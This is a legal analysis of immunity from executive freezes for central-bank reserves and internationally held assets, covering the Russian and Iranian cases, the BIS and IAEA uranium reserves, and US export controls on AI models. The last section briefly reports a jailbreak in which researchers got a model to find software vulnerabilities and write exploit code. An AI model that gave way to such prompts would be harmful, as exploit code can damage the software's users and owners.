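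Philipp Janig argues that customary law does protect state property from executive measures, but that the content of this immunity differs from that of immunity in court. Brunk recommends his survey of state practice, although she disagrees with its conclusion. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, Janig would take account of the host state's public policy concerns. A host state could act against foreign state property to prevent or investigate crimes, or to avert other threats to public safety. The property would need a real connection to the threat, and the measure could last only as long as the threat did. He draws partly on cases about people and documents with strong protection. For instance, the ICJ accepted in 1980 that police may briefly arrest a diplomat to stop an assault, and border authorities sometimes hold a suspect's passport even though it belongs to the issuing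 state.

Under this approach, a host state could freeze Russia's reserves if it showed that Russia would probably use them to pay for the war. It could not confiscate them. It would also have trouble keeping them frozen after the war merely to obtain reparations, because the exception covers only the prevention of harm. The EU's December 2025 regulation, which makes paying reparations a condition of release, would then need another justification.

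Janig's solution is attractive because it fits what states seem to do, which is to freeze reserves but hesitate to take them. Its weakness is that a brief arrest and a confiscated passport are far milder measures than immobilising €210 billion for years. Host states would also be the first to judge whether their own public safety was at risk. President Biden treated a humanitarian crisis in Afghanistan as a threat to American security, and if the exception were that broad, the immunity would protect very little.

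### Why the Russian freeze may be lawful anyway

Many who accept the wider immunity still think the freeze of Russia's reserves is lawful as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that international law allows as a temporary response to another state's breach. A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply with its obligations, and it must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. A freeze meets these conditions fairly easily when the breach is a war of aggression, since the central bank keeps title and the host state can release the money. States must normally give notice first, but they may act urgently to preserve their rights, and a warning would have let Russia withdraw its reserves. The main difficulty is that Russia attacked Ukraine, while the reserves are in other countries. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility left open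 whether states that are not directly injured may take countermeasures. Moiseienko argues that they may, because every state owes all the others a duty not to wage aggressive war, though he concedes that powerful states could abuse such a right. He considers it "virtually certain" that the freeze is a lawful countermeasure, while Van der Horst says only that it could be one. The argument would be harder to make if Russia ended the war but refused to pay reparations, because the duty to pay may not be owed to all states. Brunk doubts that it is, though Moiseienko thinks it probably is.

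If Brunk is right about immunity, a freeze does not breach it, so the host state does not need to meet these conditions to excuse a breach of immunity. The dispute therefore matters most to a central bank whose state has done nothing unlawful. On the narrow view, the law of immunity does not protect its reserves from the host state's executive, while on the wide view the host state would need an exception such as Janig's to freeze them.

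### Iran's attempts to be heard

An owner that believes a freeze is unlawful needs a court with the power to rule on it. The ICJ is the obvious choice, but it can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there in 2016, in *Certain Iranian Assets*, relying on their 1955 Treaty of Amity, which let either country take disputes about the treaty to the ICJ. Iran challenged the blocking order, the legislation and the court decisions that had deprived its central bank of the bonds. In February 2019 the ICJ ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the sovereign immunity claims, because the treaty did not cover immunity.

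Both countries then changed their positions. As Letzler describes, Iran had told American courts that its central bank's activities were not commercial, which helped it claim immunity. At the ICJ it needed the bank to count as a "company", which the treaty protected, so it told the Court how profitable the bank's foreign currency sales and investments were. The United States abandoned its earlier view that the bank's activities were commercial. In March 2023 the Court held that the bank's activities were not commercial for the purposes of the treaty and that it was not a company. Several judges criticised this part of the judgment, and some thought it contradicted the Court's 2019 ruling. The 2023 judgment left the bank without the treaty's protection for companies, and the Court could not consider the protection it might have had as a sovereign.

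The EU's courts are easier to reach. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company or other legal person can ask them to annul an EU measure that directly affects it, subject to some further conditions. In 2021 the Court of Justice accepted that even a state, Venezuela, could bring such a case. The courts can also consider customary international law. Iran's central bank challenged the EU's 2012 freeze of its funds in these courts, but it did not argue that the freeze had breached its immunity. This omission may have been tactical and proves little about the law, but it meant the argument was still untested when Russia's reserves became the subject of a much larger case.

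### The Bank of Russia in Luxembourg

On 27 February 2026 the Bank of Russia asked the EU's General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the regulation that had frozen its assets without an expiry date (Case T-150/26). The Bank argues that the regulation violates its property rights, its right of access to justice and its sovereign immunity (The Moscow Times, *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU's Indefinite Asset Freeze in European Court*, 2026). The detailed grounds were still unpublished in March, so most of what is known about them comes from the Bank's own announcements (O'Kane, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026).

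The Bank argues that the regulation denies it access to justice by banning the enforcement of judgments and arbitration awards against custodians, which leaves it unable to protect its rights even if it wins a case elsewhere. It also objects to calling the freeze "temporary". JURIST's *Bank of Russia challenges European Commission over frozen assets* reports the Bank's argument that a freeze lasting until Russia ends the war and pays compensation is in effect indefinite. This could also matter for immunity, because a measure must be able to end to qualify as a countermeasure or fall under Janig's exception.

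In its remaining plea, the Bank argues that the Council needed unanimity under Article 215, the treaty's usual basis for economic sanctions, and avoided it by using a qualified majority. An Article 215 regulation itself needs only a qualified majority, but the Council must first take a foreign policy decision, which any government can veto. Hungary has also challenged the same regulation in C-186/26, which the Austrian Parliament's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case T-150/26* (2026) lists alongside the Bank's case. A different Hungarian challenge, to aid for Ukraine from frozen Russian assets, failed in September 2026, according to Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026).

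According to Belga's *Russian central bank challenges indefinite asset freeze before EU court*, a European Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "full confidence" that the regulation was compatible with EU and international law. The EU has an advantage on immunity because of how its courts treat customary law. In a 2011 case brought by American airlines, the Court of Justice held that customary rules are less precise than treaties, so judges should ask only whether the EU institutions made a manifest error in applying them. If specialists consider the immunity question finely balanced, the central bank will find it hard to show that the Council's answer was manifestly wrong. The General Court could therefore reject the immunity plea without deciding whether immunity covers executive freezes. It could also annul the regulation because of the voting procedure, without considering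 immunity.

The case was still in its early stages in October 2026. *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, describes three orders on who may take part. The court allowed 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs to intervene on the Council's side. The 12 states are Denmark, Germany, Estonia, Spain, France, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Finland and Sweden, but not Belgium, where most of the money is held.

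The Bank had objected that the applications were too short to show why these parties wanted to join, that they promised no new arguments, and that so many participants would slow the case down. It also said that the governments' motives were political. These objections were unlikely to succeed against the member states and the Commission, which do not need to show an interest in the outcome. Private parties do, and the court rejected the applications of two companies, Hulley Enterprises and Veteran Petroleum. Both are former shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos and hold very large arbitration awards against Russia. Immunity from execution exists to prevent creditors like these from seizing a state's assets.

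### The later challenges

The Bank brought a second case on 22 May 2026, according to Interfax's *Central Bank of Russia challenges in EU court regulation allowing regulator's assets* (2026). The case challenges a regulation of 24 February 2026 that set up the EU's financial support for Ukraine in 2026 and 2027. The Bank says that one could read the regulation as allowing Ukraine to repay its loan with the Bank's assets, which would make them hidden collateral, and it again pleads immunity. If the regulation did permit this, the plea would be stronger than in the case about the freeze, because even the EU's leaked paper defended only reversible measures that did not confiscate anything. But the court may well find the complaint too speculative, because it concerns what one interpretation of the regulation might allow in the future.

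The third challenge grew out of the Bank's lawsuit against Euroclear in a Moscow commercial court, which awarded the Bank €200 billion on 15 May 2026 and later ordered immediate enforcement. The judgment cannot be enforced in the EU while the freeze regulation applies, but lawyers told Reuters before the ruling that Russia might go after property that Euroclear has elsewhere, for example in Kazakhstan, China or the United Arab Emirates. In June Euroclear sued the Bank in Belgium to block the Moscow ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026).

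On 23 July the Council adopted a regulation that lets courts in the member states bar Russian parties from seeking recognition or enforcement of certain Russian judgments anywhere in the world. The Bank challenged this provision in September. RAPSI's *ЦБ РФ оспорил в суде ЕС механизм блокировки решений российских судов* (2026) reports that the Bank considers the provision an attempt to interfere in the Belgian case. The Bank objects that EU courts could impose financial penalties for conduct outside the EU, and it relies on legal certainty, access to justice and, again, immunity.

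Immunity is a more natural argument here than in T-150/26. The July regulation works through courts, and a Belgian judge who ordered the Bank of Russia to stop litigating in Kazakhstan, and fined it for refusing, would be exercising judicial power over a foreign state's central bank. That could raise an immunity question even on Brunk's view. The Bank would not first have to prove that immunity restrains the executive, though it might still lose, for example if a court treated its dealings with Euroclear as commercial or found that it had submitted to the court's jurisdiction.

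### What a foreign state can argue in American courts

A foreign central bank has fewer arguments in the United States. It can sue OFAC under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies, and argue that the freeze exceeds the emergency statute or is arbitrary. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling shows that judges will hold a president to the wording of that statute, but the wording clearly allows freezing foreign property, and courts usually defer to the executive on whether there is a threat to national security.

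Sovereign immunity would add little protection against an executive freeze. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 does not mention blocking orders, and Letzler notes that the Supreme Court has for two centuries regarded foreign sovereign immunity as a matter of "grace and comity", a courtesy the United States extends rather than an obligation. Since *The Paquete Habana* in 1900, the Court has also let a controlling act of Congress or the executive override customary international law. An American judge could therefore uphold a freeze while believing that it broke customary law.

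Constitutional claims are difficult too. The US constitution guarantees due process to every "person", but federal appeals courts have held that foreign states are not persons in this sense. A central bank would have to persuade the court that it was separate enough from its government to count as one, an argument in tension with its claim to a state's immunity. The parties may also dispute who can bring the case. American courts let only a government that the president recognises sue on a foreign state's behalf, so a president who withdraws recognition, as happened with Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela, can prevent the people who run the central bank from challenging the freeze.

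### The freeze while a case is running

Filing a case does not release the money, because under Article 278 of the EU treaty a challenged measure remains in force unless the court suspends it. To obtain a suspension, the Bank of Russia would have to show that it had a plausible case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The EU's courts seldom regard financial loss as irreparable, because money can usually make up for it later. The judges would also weigh the Bank's interest against the Council's, and a suspension that let €210 billion leave Belgium could make a later victory for the Council pointless.

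Even a judgment in the Bank's favour would not take effect at once, because the General Court's annulment of a regulation takes effect only after the time for an appeal has passed or the Court of Justice has dismissed the appeal. The 2022 ban might also still be in force. In the United States, the central bank would need a preliminary injunction, for which it must show, among other things, that it is likely to win and that the injunction would serve the public interest. A central bank that needs $200 million for fuel this month is unlikely to get it through a court in time, whichever theory of immunity is right.

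## Legal protections that do name executive action

A central bank that challenges a freeze as illegal has to argue that an unwritten rule binds ministers as well as judges. The United Nations does not need this argument to protect its own money, because the 1946 text setting out its privileges explicitly covers executive action. Governments had already made broadly similar promises to the IMF in 1944 and to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in 1930. Lawyers therefore know how to write a protection against blocking orders, but how much it helps depends on whose property it covers, which states have accepted it, and what the custodian decides to do.

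### The wording

Section 2 of the convention on the UN's privileges (United Nations, 1946) protects the organisation's property from creditors by giving it immunity from "every form of legal process" unless the organisation waives it. Section 3 protects against governments as well, making the UN's property and assets immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and "any other form of interference, whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action". Both sections apply wherever the property is and whoever holds it, so they cover property held by a custodian. If the $10 billion in New York belonged to the UN, an order that stopped the custodian from selling the bonds would plainly be interference by executive action, and there would be no need to rely on an Austrian opinion about a railway tunnel.

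The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, also covers court action and other government action separately. In the 1944 text of Article IX (held by the National Library of New Zealand), section 3 is headed "Immunity from Judicial Process" and section 4 "Immunity from other Action". Section 4 protects the IMF's property from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other form of "seizure" by executive or legislative action. "Seizure" is narrower than the UN's term, "interference". Governments that freeze assets insist that the owner keeps title, so a government might argue that a freeze is not a seizure.

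Section 6 closes most of this gap. It frees the IMF's property and assets from "restrictions, regulations, controls, and moratoria of any nature", which closely describes a blocking order. The section applies only as far as the IMF needs it to carry out its work under the Articles. A government could therefore dispute whether the IMF needed a particular asset, but it would be unlikely to succeed over money the IMF was about to lend.

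Most of the acts listed in Article 10 of the *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) are ones that governments commit, though the article does not mention the executive. In peace and in war, it protects the BIS from having its property seized, requisitioned or confiscated, from bans or limits on moving gold or currency across borders, and from "any other similar measures". The list does not name freezes, but a freeze has much the same effect as a ban on sending currency abroad, so it would very likely count as a similar measure.

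The more important difference is whose property these texts protect. The UN and IMF provisions cover only what those organisations own, so they do not protect a member country's reserves in New York, even if the country holds them to repay the IMF. Article 10 covers the BIS's own property and also "all deposits and other funds entrusted to it", so a central bank can gain this protection for its money by moving it to the BIS.

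| | UN convention, 1946 | IMF Articles | BIS charter, 1930, and protocol, 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose property | The UN's own | The IMF's own | The BIS's own, and deposits entrusted to it |
| Against which official acts | Any interference by any branch of government | Seizure, and restrictions that would hinder the IMF's work | Expropriation, seizure, export restrictions and similar measures |
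| Where it binds | States that have joined the convention | All IMF members | Switzerland and the other governments that have joined |
| Who settles disputes | The International Court of Justice, in an opinion that both sides agree to accept | The IMF's own governing bodies | An arbitral tribunal, for disputes between the BIS and Switzerland |

If Switzerland interfered with a central bank's deposit at the BIS, the BIS could take Switzerland to arbitration under the charter, but the central bank could not.

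### How firmly Switzerland is bound

In the *Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930), Switzerland promised Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan that it would give the BIS's charter the force of law and would not repeal or amend it without their agreement. The charter makes the BIS's statutes prevail over any conflicting Swiss law, present or future.

Article 4(4) of the BIS's headquarters agreement, the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse et la Banque des Règlements internationaux* (1987), bars anyone from taking measures of execution against deposits at the BIS without its express prior consent. The examples include *blocage* (blocking), which sounds like a freeze, but a Swiss minister could argue that the word covers only what courts and debt offices do for creditors, because it appears in a list of measures for enforcing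 or securing claims. Article 9 is more useful against a minister because it lets the BIS receive, hold, convert and transfer funds of any kind and dispose of them freely.

Article 25 of the agreement also preserves the Swiss government's right to take all useful precautions for the country's security, provided that it contacts the BIS as quickly as circumstances permit to agree on how to protect the bank's interests. Article 29 lets either side end the agreement on two years' notice. Both articles give Switzerland only limited freedom. The exception in Article 25 covers only "the present agreement", and the 1930 charter contains no security exception. Under Article 30, the agreement does not reduce the privileges that the BIS already had. A government that froze deposits on security grounds would still have to justify the freeze under Article 10 of the charter.

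Other countries matter too, because the BIS does not keep all its depositors' assets in Basel. A central bank may have a claim on the BIS for gold in a London vault. Governments addressed this in a protocol they signed in Brussels in 1936. According to its preamble, in the version published by the Polish government, the signatories other than Switzerland had already granted immunities to the BIS's property and to assets entrusted to it. The protocol clarifies that these immunities also cover assets the BIS has deposited with third parties. The BIS says representatives of 16 governments signed it and many more governments have joined since.

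The British government soon had to decide whether to respect these promises. After Germany occupied Prague in March 1939, the directors of the Czechoslovak national bank, under German pressure, told the BIS to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to the account of Germany's central bank. The Bank of England, which held the gold for the BIS, carried out the instruction. In May the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that, according to the government's lawyers, the agreements of 1930 and 1936 did not allow the government to stop the Bank of England from obeying its customer. The legal protection worked as its drafters had intended, but a freeze would have served the gold's real owner better than the transfer to Germany. This is a serious argument against making any deposit completely immune from the host state, since the person giving the instructions may be acting under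 threat.

### Argentina's creditors in Basel

The two funds pursuing Argentina's reserves in New York also pursued the money its central bank had moved to the BIS. In November 2009 they persuaded a judge in Basel to attach all accounts at the BIS in the name of Argentina or its central bank, for claims of about 1.03 billion Swiss francs plus interest. The local debt office sent the BIS notices forbidding it to pay out or dispose of the money.

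The BIS wrote to the debt office and its supervisory authority instead of contesting the attachment before the judge who had ordered it. It pointed out that it was an international organisation and that the headquarters agreement exempted the deposits. The Swiss foreign ministry confirmed this, and the supervisory authority declared the attachment orders void in April 2010.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court agreed in *136 III 379* (2010). The funds had argued that an international organisation's immunity should extend only as far as its work requires, and that courts should assess the need case by case. The court had previously let creditors attach the salaries of international organisations' employees because this caused the organisations little trouble, but it thought the comparison with those cases hopeless. Taking deposits from central banks is the BIS's purpose, and an official ban on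 paying out billions would affect the core of its work.

The funds' better argument was that Argentina was abusing the system by defaulting on its debts and then putting billions beyond its creditors' reach through a central bank that the government controlled. The court did not decide whether this was true. It concluded that an international organisation would lose its independence if national judges could rule on which uses of its immunity were abusive, so they had to follow the organisation's own view. The BIS had refused to lift the immunity, so the funds' argument failed.

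This left the funds with no court to hear their objection, which raises a problem under the European Convention on Human Rights. When immunity bars someone from one court, the European Court of Human Rights normally asks whether they have a reasonable alternative. The Swiss judges acknowledged that the funds could only ask the Swiss government to raise the matter with the BIS, but still found the immunity compatible with the convention.

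The funds then asked the foreign ministry to intervene. It refused, and they sued again. In *137 I 371* (2011), the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that it could not hear the case. Under the headquarters agreement, Switzerland and the BIS will cooperate to prevent abuse of the immunities, but the government is free to decide whether to raise a particular case, and no outside party has a right to make it do so.

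These rulings concern creditors, so they do not prove that a Swiss court would stop the Swiss government from freezing a deposit. They do show that the protection is strong when the BIS wants to use it, but that the depositor does not control it, since Article 4(4) gives the power of consent to the BIS alone. If the BIS had agreed to the attachment, Argentina's central bank would have had to rely on its own immunity as a central bank.

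### What the BIS did about Russia in 2022

The BIS can handle currency and reserve transactions for its member central banks, which included the Bank of Russia. After Western governments announced sanctions on the Bank of Russia at the end of February 2022, Regtech Africa reported that economists did not know whether the sanctions would stop it from using its BIS accounts in Basel.

The BIS answered the question within two weeks. On 28 February its spokeswoman, Jill Forde, told journalists that it would "follow sanctions as applicable" and would not be a way around them (Reuters, *BIS says won't be avenue for Russia sanctions to be circumvented*, 2022). On 10 March the BIS announced that it had suspended the Bank of Russia's access to all its services, meetings and other activities (Reuters, *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services*, 2022). The National Bank of Ukraine said in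 *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank's Access to BIS Services* that the decision came after it had appealed to the BIS to act.

The words "as applicable", which the BIS repeated in a statement quoted in Al Arabiya's *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia* (2022), leave its legal reasoning unclear. It might have considered some sanctions binding, or it might have followed them as a matter of policy. Either way, it did not use its immunity to keep serving the Bank of Russia. Switzerland, its host country, had announced on 28 February that it would adopt the EU's sanctions. The central banks of Belgium, France, Germany, Britain, Italy and Japan founded the BIS with a group of American banks, and all seven countries took part in the sanctions.

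The BIS would also have struggled to do anything else. It cannot pay out dollars or euros without banks in the United States and Europe, and those banks had orders not to deal with Russia's central bank. Article 10 of the charter might have given the BIS a good claim against a government that interfered with such a payment, but it would have had to bring that claim against several of its own members, for the benefit of Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine.

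Article 10 restrains governments but does not oblige the BIS to pay, so it does not help a depositor whom the BIS itself refuses to serve. That depositor's remedy is a contract claim. Under the headquarters agreement, the BIS has no immunity from civil or commercial suits that its contracting partners bring over banking transactions, unless they have agreed to arbitration. A partner that wins a final judgment can enforce it against the BIS's assets. In principle, a central bank could therefore sue the BIS for withholding its money. Whether it would win depends on the terms of the account, and banks' terms often let them refuse transactions that might expose them to sanctions.

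### Immunities that a president can withdraw

The United States protects some organisations more securely than others. Congress put sections 2 to 9 of the IMF's Article IX into American law in 1945, through a provision of the U.S. Code. A president who wanted to remove the IMF's freedom from restrictions and controls would need Congress to change the statute.

Many other organisations rely on the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. It covers an organisation only if the United States takes part in it under a treaty or an act of Congress and the president has designated it by executive order. Under the version in the U.S. Code (2016), the president may withhold, withdraw or attach conditions to any of the Act's immunities in light of the organisation's functions. He may also revoke the designation if the organisation abuses its privileges "or for any other reason, at any time".

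Presidents have used their power to choose which immunities an organisation receives. When Ronald Reagan designated Interpol, the international police organisation, in 1983, he left out the protection of its property from search and confiscation. Barack Obama added it in 2009, and neither decision needed a vote in Congress.

Even an organisation with every immunity in the International Organizations Immunities Act is less protected than the UN. The Act protects its property from search and confiscation but does not mention interference or restrictions. A freeze involves no search and does not transfer ownership, so the Act's wording would allow it. The Act's protection from lawsuits is also weaker than it looks. It gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this means the immunity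 foreign governments have now, which has an exception for commercial activity, rather than the nearly absolute immunity they had in 1945, when the Act was passed.

Suppose a new international organisation held assets in New York for several countries and depended on this Act. The president could freeze the assets without changing its immunities. If the organisation raised another legal objection based on its status, he could revoke its designation by order and then freeze the assets. Other countries might complain that he had broken a treaty with them, if there was one. An organisation that wants protection from the American executive therefore needs it in a statute or in a treaty that has force in American courts, as the IMF has.

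### The International Criminal Court's suppliers

Even a strong agreement with the host state does not bind other states. The International Criminal Court sits in The Hague. Its member states drew up an agreement on its privileges in 2002, which protects its property from interference by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action, in almost the same words as the UN convention. The Netherlands has not tried to interfere with the court. The United States has never joined the court or the agreement.

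On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which declared the International Criminal Court's investigations of American and Israeli personnel a national emergency. The order rests on the same emergency powers as the freeze of Russia's reserves. It blocks the property of people the government designates and forbids Americans to provide them with funds, goods or services. The government first designated Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor, and by the end of 2025 it had designated eight judges and three prosecutors, including Khan.

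The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and that his bank accounts in Britain were blocked. Microsoft said that it had not stopped providing services to the court itself. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative, which suggests that it did not want to depend on Microsoft distinguishing between the court and its sanctioned officials. Nicolas Guillou of France, one of the sanctioned judges, said that American companies had closed his accounts and that some European banks were also refusing to deal with him.

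The sanctions worked because the court and its staff buy everyday services from companies that must obey American law or that depend on access to American banks. The immunity agreement does not cover those companies. No American official had to enter the court's building or give the Dutch government an order. The EU's 1996 blocking statute allows it to forbid European companies to comply with particular foreign sanctions, but the EU had not applied it to these sanctions by the end of 2025. Even if it did, a European bank would have to choose between a penalty at home and the loss of its dollar business.

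The sanctions so far have named individuals but not the court itself, and the United States could go further. If it sanctioned the court, American companies would need a licence to sell the court anything. A custodian in The Hague that relied on American software or hardware would be just as exposed, even with the best immunity agreement the Netherlands could offer.

### The uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

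Nuclear fuel is probably the closest precedent for depositing a sensitive technology to guarantee access to it. A country with nuclear power stations but no enrichment plant has to buy low-enriched uranium abroad, and a supplier could cut it off for political reasons. The country could build its own enrichment plant, but that plant could also make material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, has supported two uranium reserves meant to make such plants unnecessary. The legal protections for the two reserves are quite different.

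The IAEA owns the uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, which is kept at a metal plant in the city of Oskemen. The agency signed a host agreement with the government in August 2015 and filled the reserve in 2019 with uranium from a French and a Kazakh company. The reserve can hold up to 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fuel one large reactor. A country can buy from it if the IAEA decides that the country's supply has failed for exceptional reasons, that it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government, and that it is in good standing with the agency's inspectors.

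The IAEA owns the uranium, so its general agreement on privileges and immunities, which Kazakhstan has joined, covers the material. The 1959 agreement follows the UN convention and bars any branch of government from interfering with the IAEA's property, whoever holds it. That last point is essential because a Kazakh company, whose employees live under Kazakh law, operates the store. If Kazakhstan ordered the company not to release a shipment, Kazakhstan would breach the agreement even though it had sent no order to the IAEA.

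Even with immunity from interference, the uranium might not be able to leave the country, because nuclear material needs export and transport permits and an official can block a shipment by leaving a form unsigned. The host agreement therefore commits Kazakhstan to help the IAEA move uranium in and out of the store. This commitment differs from immunity because it requires the government to act, rather than only to leave the property alone.

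Kazakhstan also has no access to the open sea, so its promise would be of little use if its neighbours refused to let the uranium through. The IAEA therefore made transit agreements with Russia in 2015 and with China in 2017. The Russian agreement worked in 2019, when the French uranium crossed Russia on its way to the store, but Russia had no reason to stop uranium from entering a reserve it had helped to plan. It might be less willing to allow a delivery to a country it was trying to put under pressure, although the IAEA could then try the route through China.

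### Russia's reserve at Angarsk

Russia and the IAEA agreed on the other reserve in March 2010. It consists of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, which Russia paid for and pays to store. If the IAEA decides that a country qualifies, it asks Russia to supply the fuel. Russia's state nuclear company takes the uranium to a port near St Petersburg, where title passes to the IAEA. The IAEA then transfers title to the country, which has paid for the uranium.

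The uranium belongs to Russia until that moment. The IAEA's immunity protects the IAEA's property, so it covers nothing at Angarsk and begins to apply only when the uranium is about to leave the country. Before then, the buyer is protected by Russia's promise to deliver when the IAEA asks, which includes a promise to authorise the export. This promise is valuable mainly because Russia made it before anyone knew which country would need the fuel. A government that has already agreed to export to any country that meets set conditions will find it harder to refuse a particular one than a government that considers each application afresh.

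Russian officials still have to issue the licence. If they did not, Russia would be in breach of its agreement and the IAEA would have a strong complaint, but it would not have the uranium. In Kazakhstan, the IAEA could also say that its own property was being withheld. This difference may matter less in practice than in law, because the host state guards the uranium in both places.

The sanctions on Russia since 2022 have added a problem that neither party to the Angarsk agreement can solve. A buyer needs a bank to send the payment, a shipping company to collect the uranium and an insurer to cover the voyage, and any of them might refuse to deal with Russia's nuclear industry even where the sanctions allow it.

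No country is known to have drawn on either reserve, so Kazakhstan and Russia have never had to let the uranium go to a buyer they would have preferred to refuse.

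## Executive powers that can reach escrowed model weights

The United States government has already restricted foreign access to AI models, the kind of decision that Kazakhstan and Russia have so far avoided over uranium. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department dropped the requirement 18 days later. The models were not in escrow, but the department could have sent much the same letter to a custodian.

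### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its story, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before the "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any destination or any "foreign person". An export sends an item out of the United States, a re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it between people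 in the same foreign country. The letter also covered "deemed exports", in which a company releases technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. It had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company would obey but believed the order was a misunderstanding.

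Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) takes the government's case from David Sacks, formerly the White House's leading AI adviser. He said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

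Anthropic answered that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It had an obvious interest in that result, but the department had published no evidence against it. There may also have been another reason, as *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer cautions that the report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

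On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It removed the Mythos licence requirement for "entities identified in Annex A", their foreign employees and those of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable remained, and foreign governments still did not know when they would get either model. According to Gizmodo, President Trump had already refused a British request for an exemption.

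The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the promises by Anthropic that Lutnick cited as grounds for lifting the controls. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. The last promise gave the government some influence over models that did not yet exist. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

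Some European politicians called this a "kill switch". Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the order was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since the order made no distinction between allies and adversaries and Americans lost the models too. But a country that depended on access would still have lost it because of a quarrel between Washington and a developer.

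### The letter and the law behind it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation or a judge's involvement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but it had never sent one this broad.

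The letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 permits interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

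Neither provision fits the order well. The risk of Chinese military intelligence using Fable does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but describes a worldwide requirement on these grounds as "without precedent". Section 4817 also has a procedure for identifying emerging technologies, which includes consultation between agencies and public notice. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed this procedure and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

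These objections are harder to raise in court than objections to sanctions. Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under the Act from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Its position was close to that of an escrow beneficiary. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable and had built its platform on the model. The contract bound Anthropic, but it gave Legion no way to make Anthropic defy the government. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed the order Legion was challenging.

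### Whether access to a model is an export

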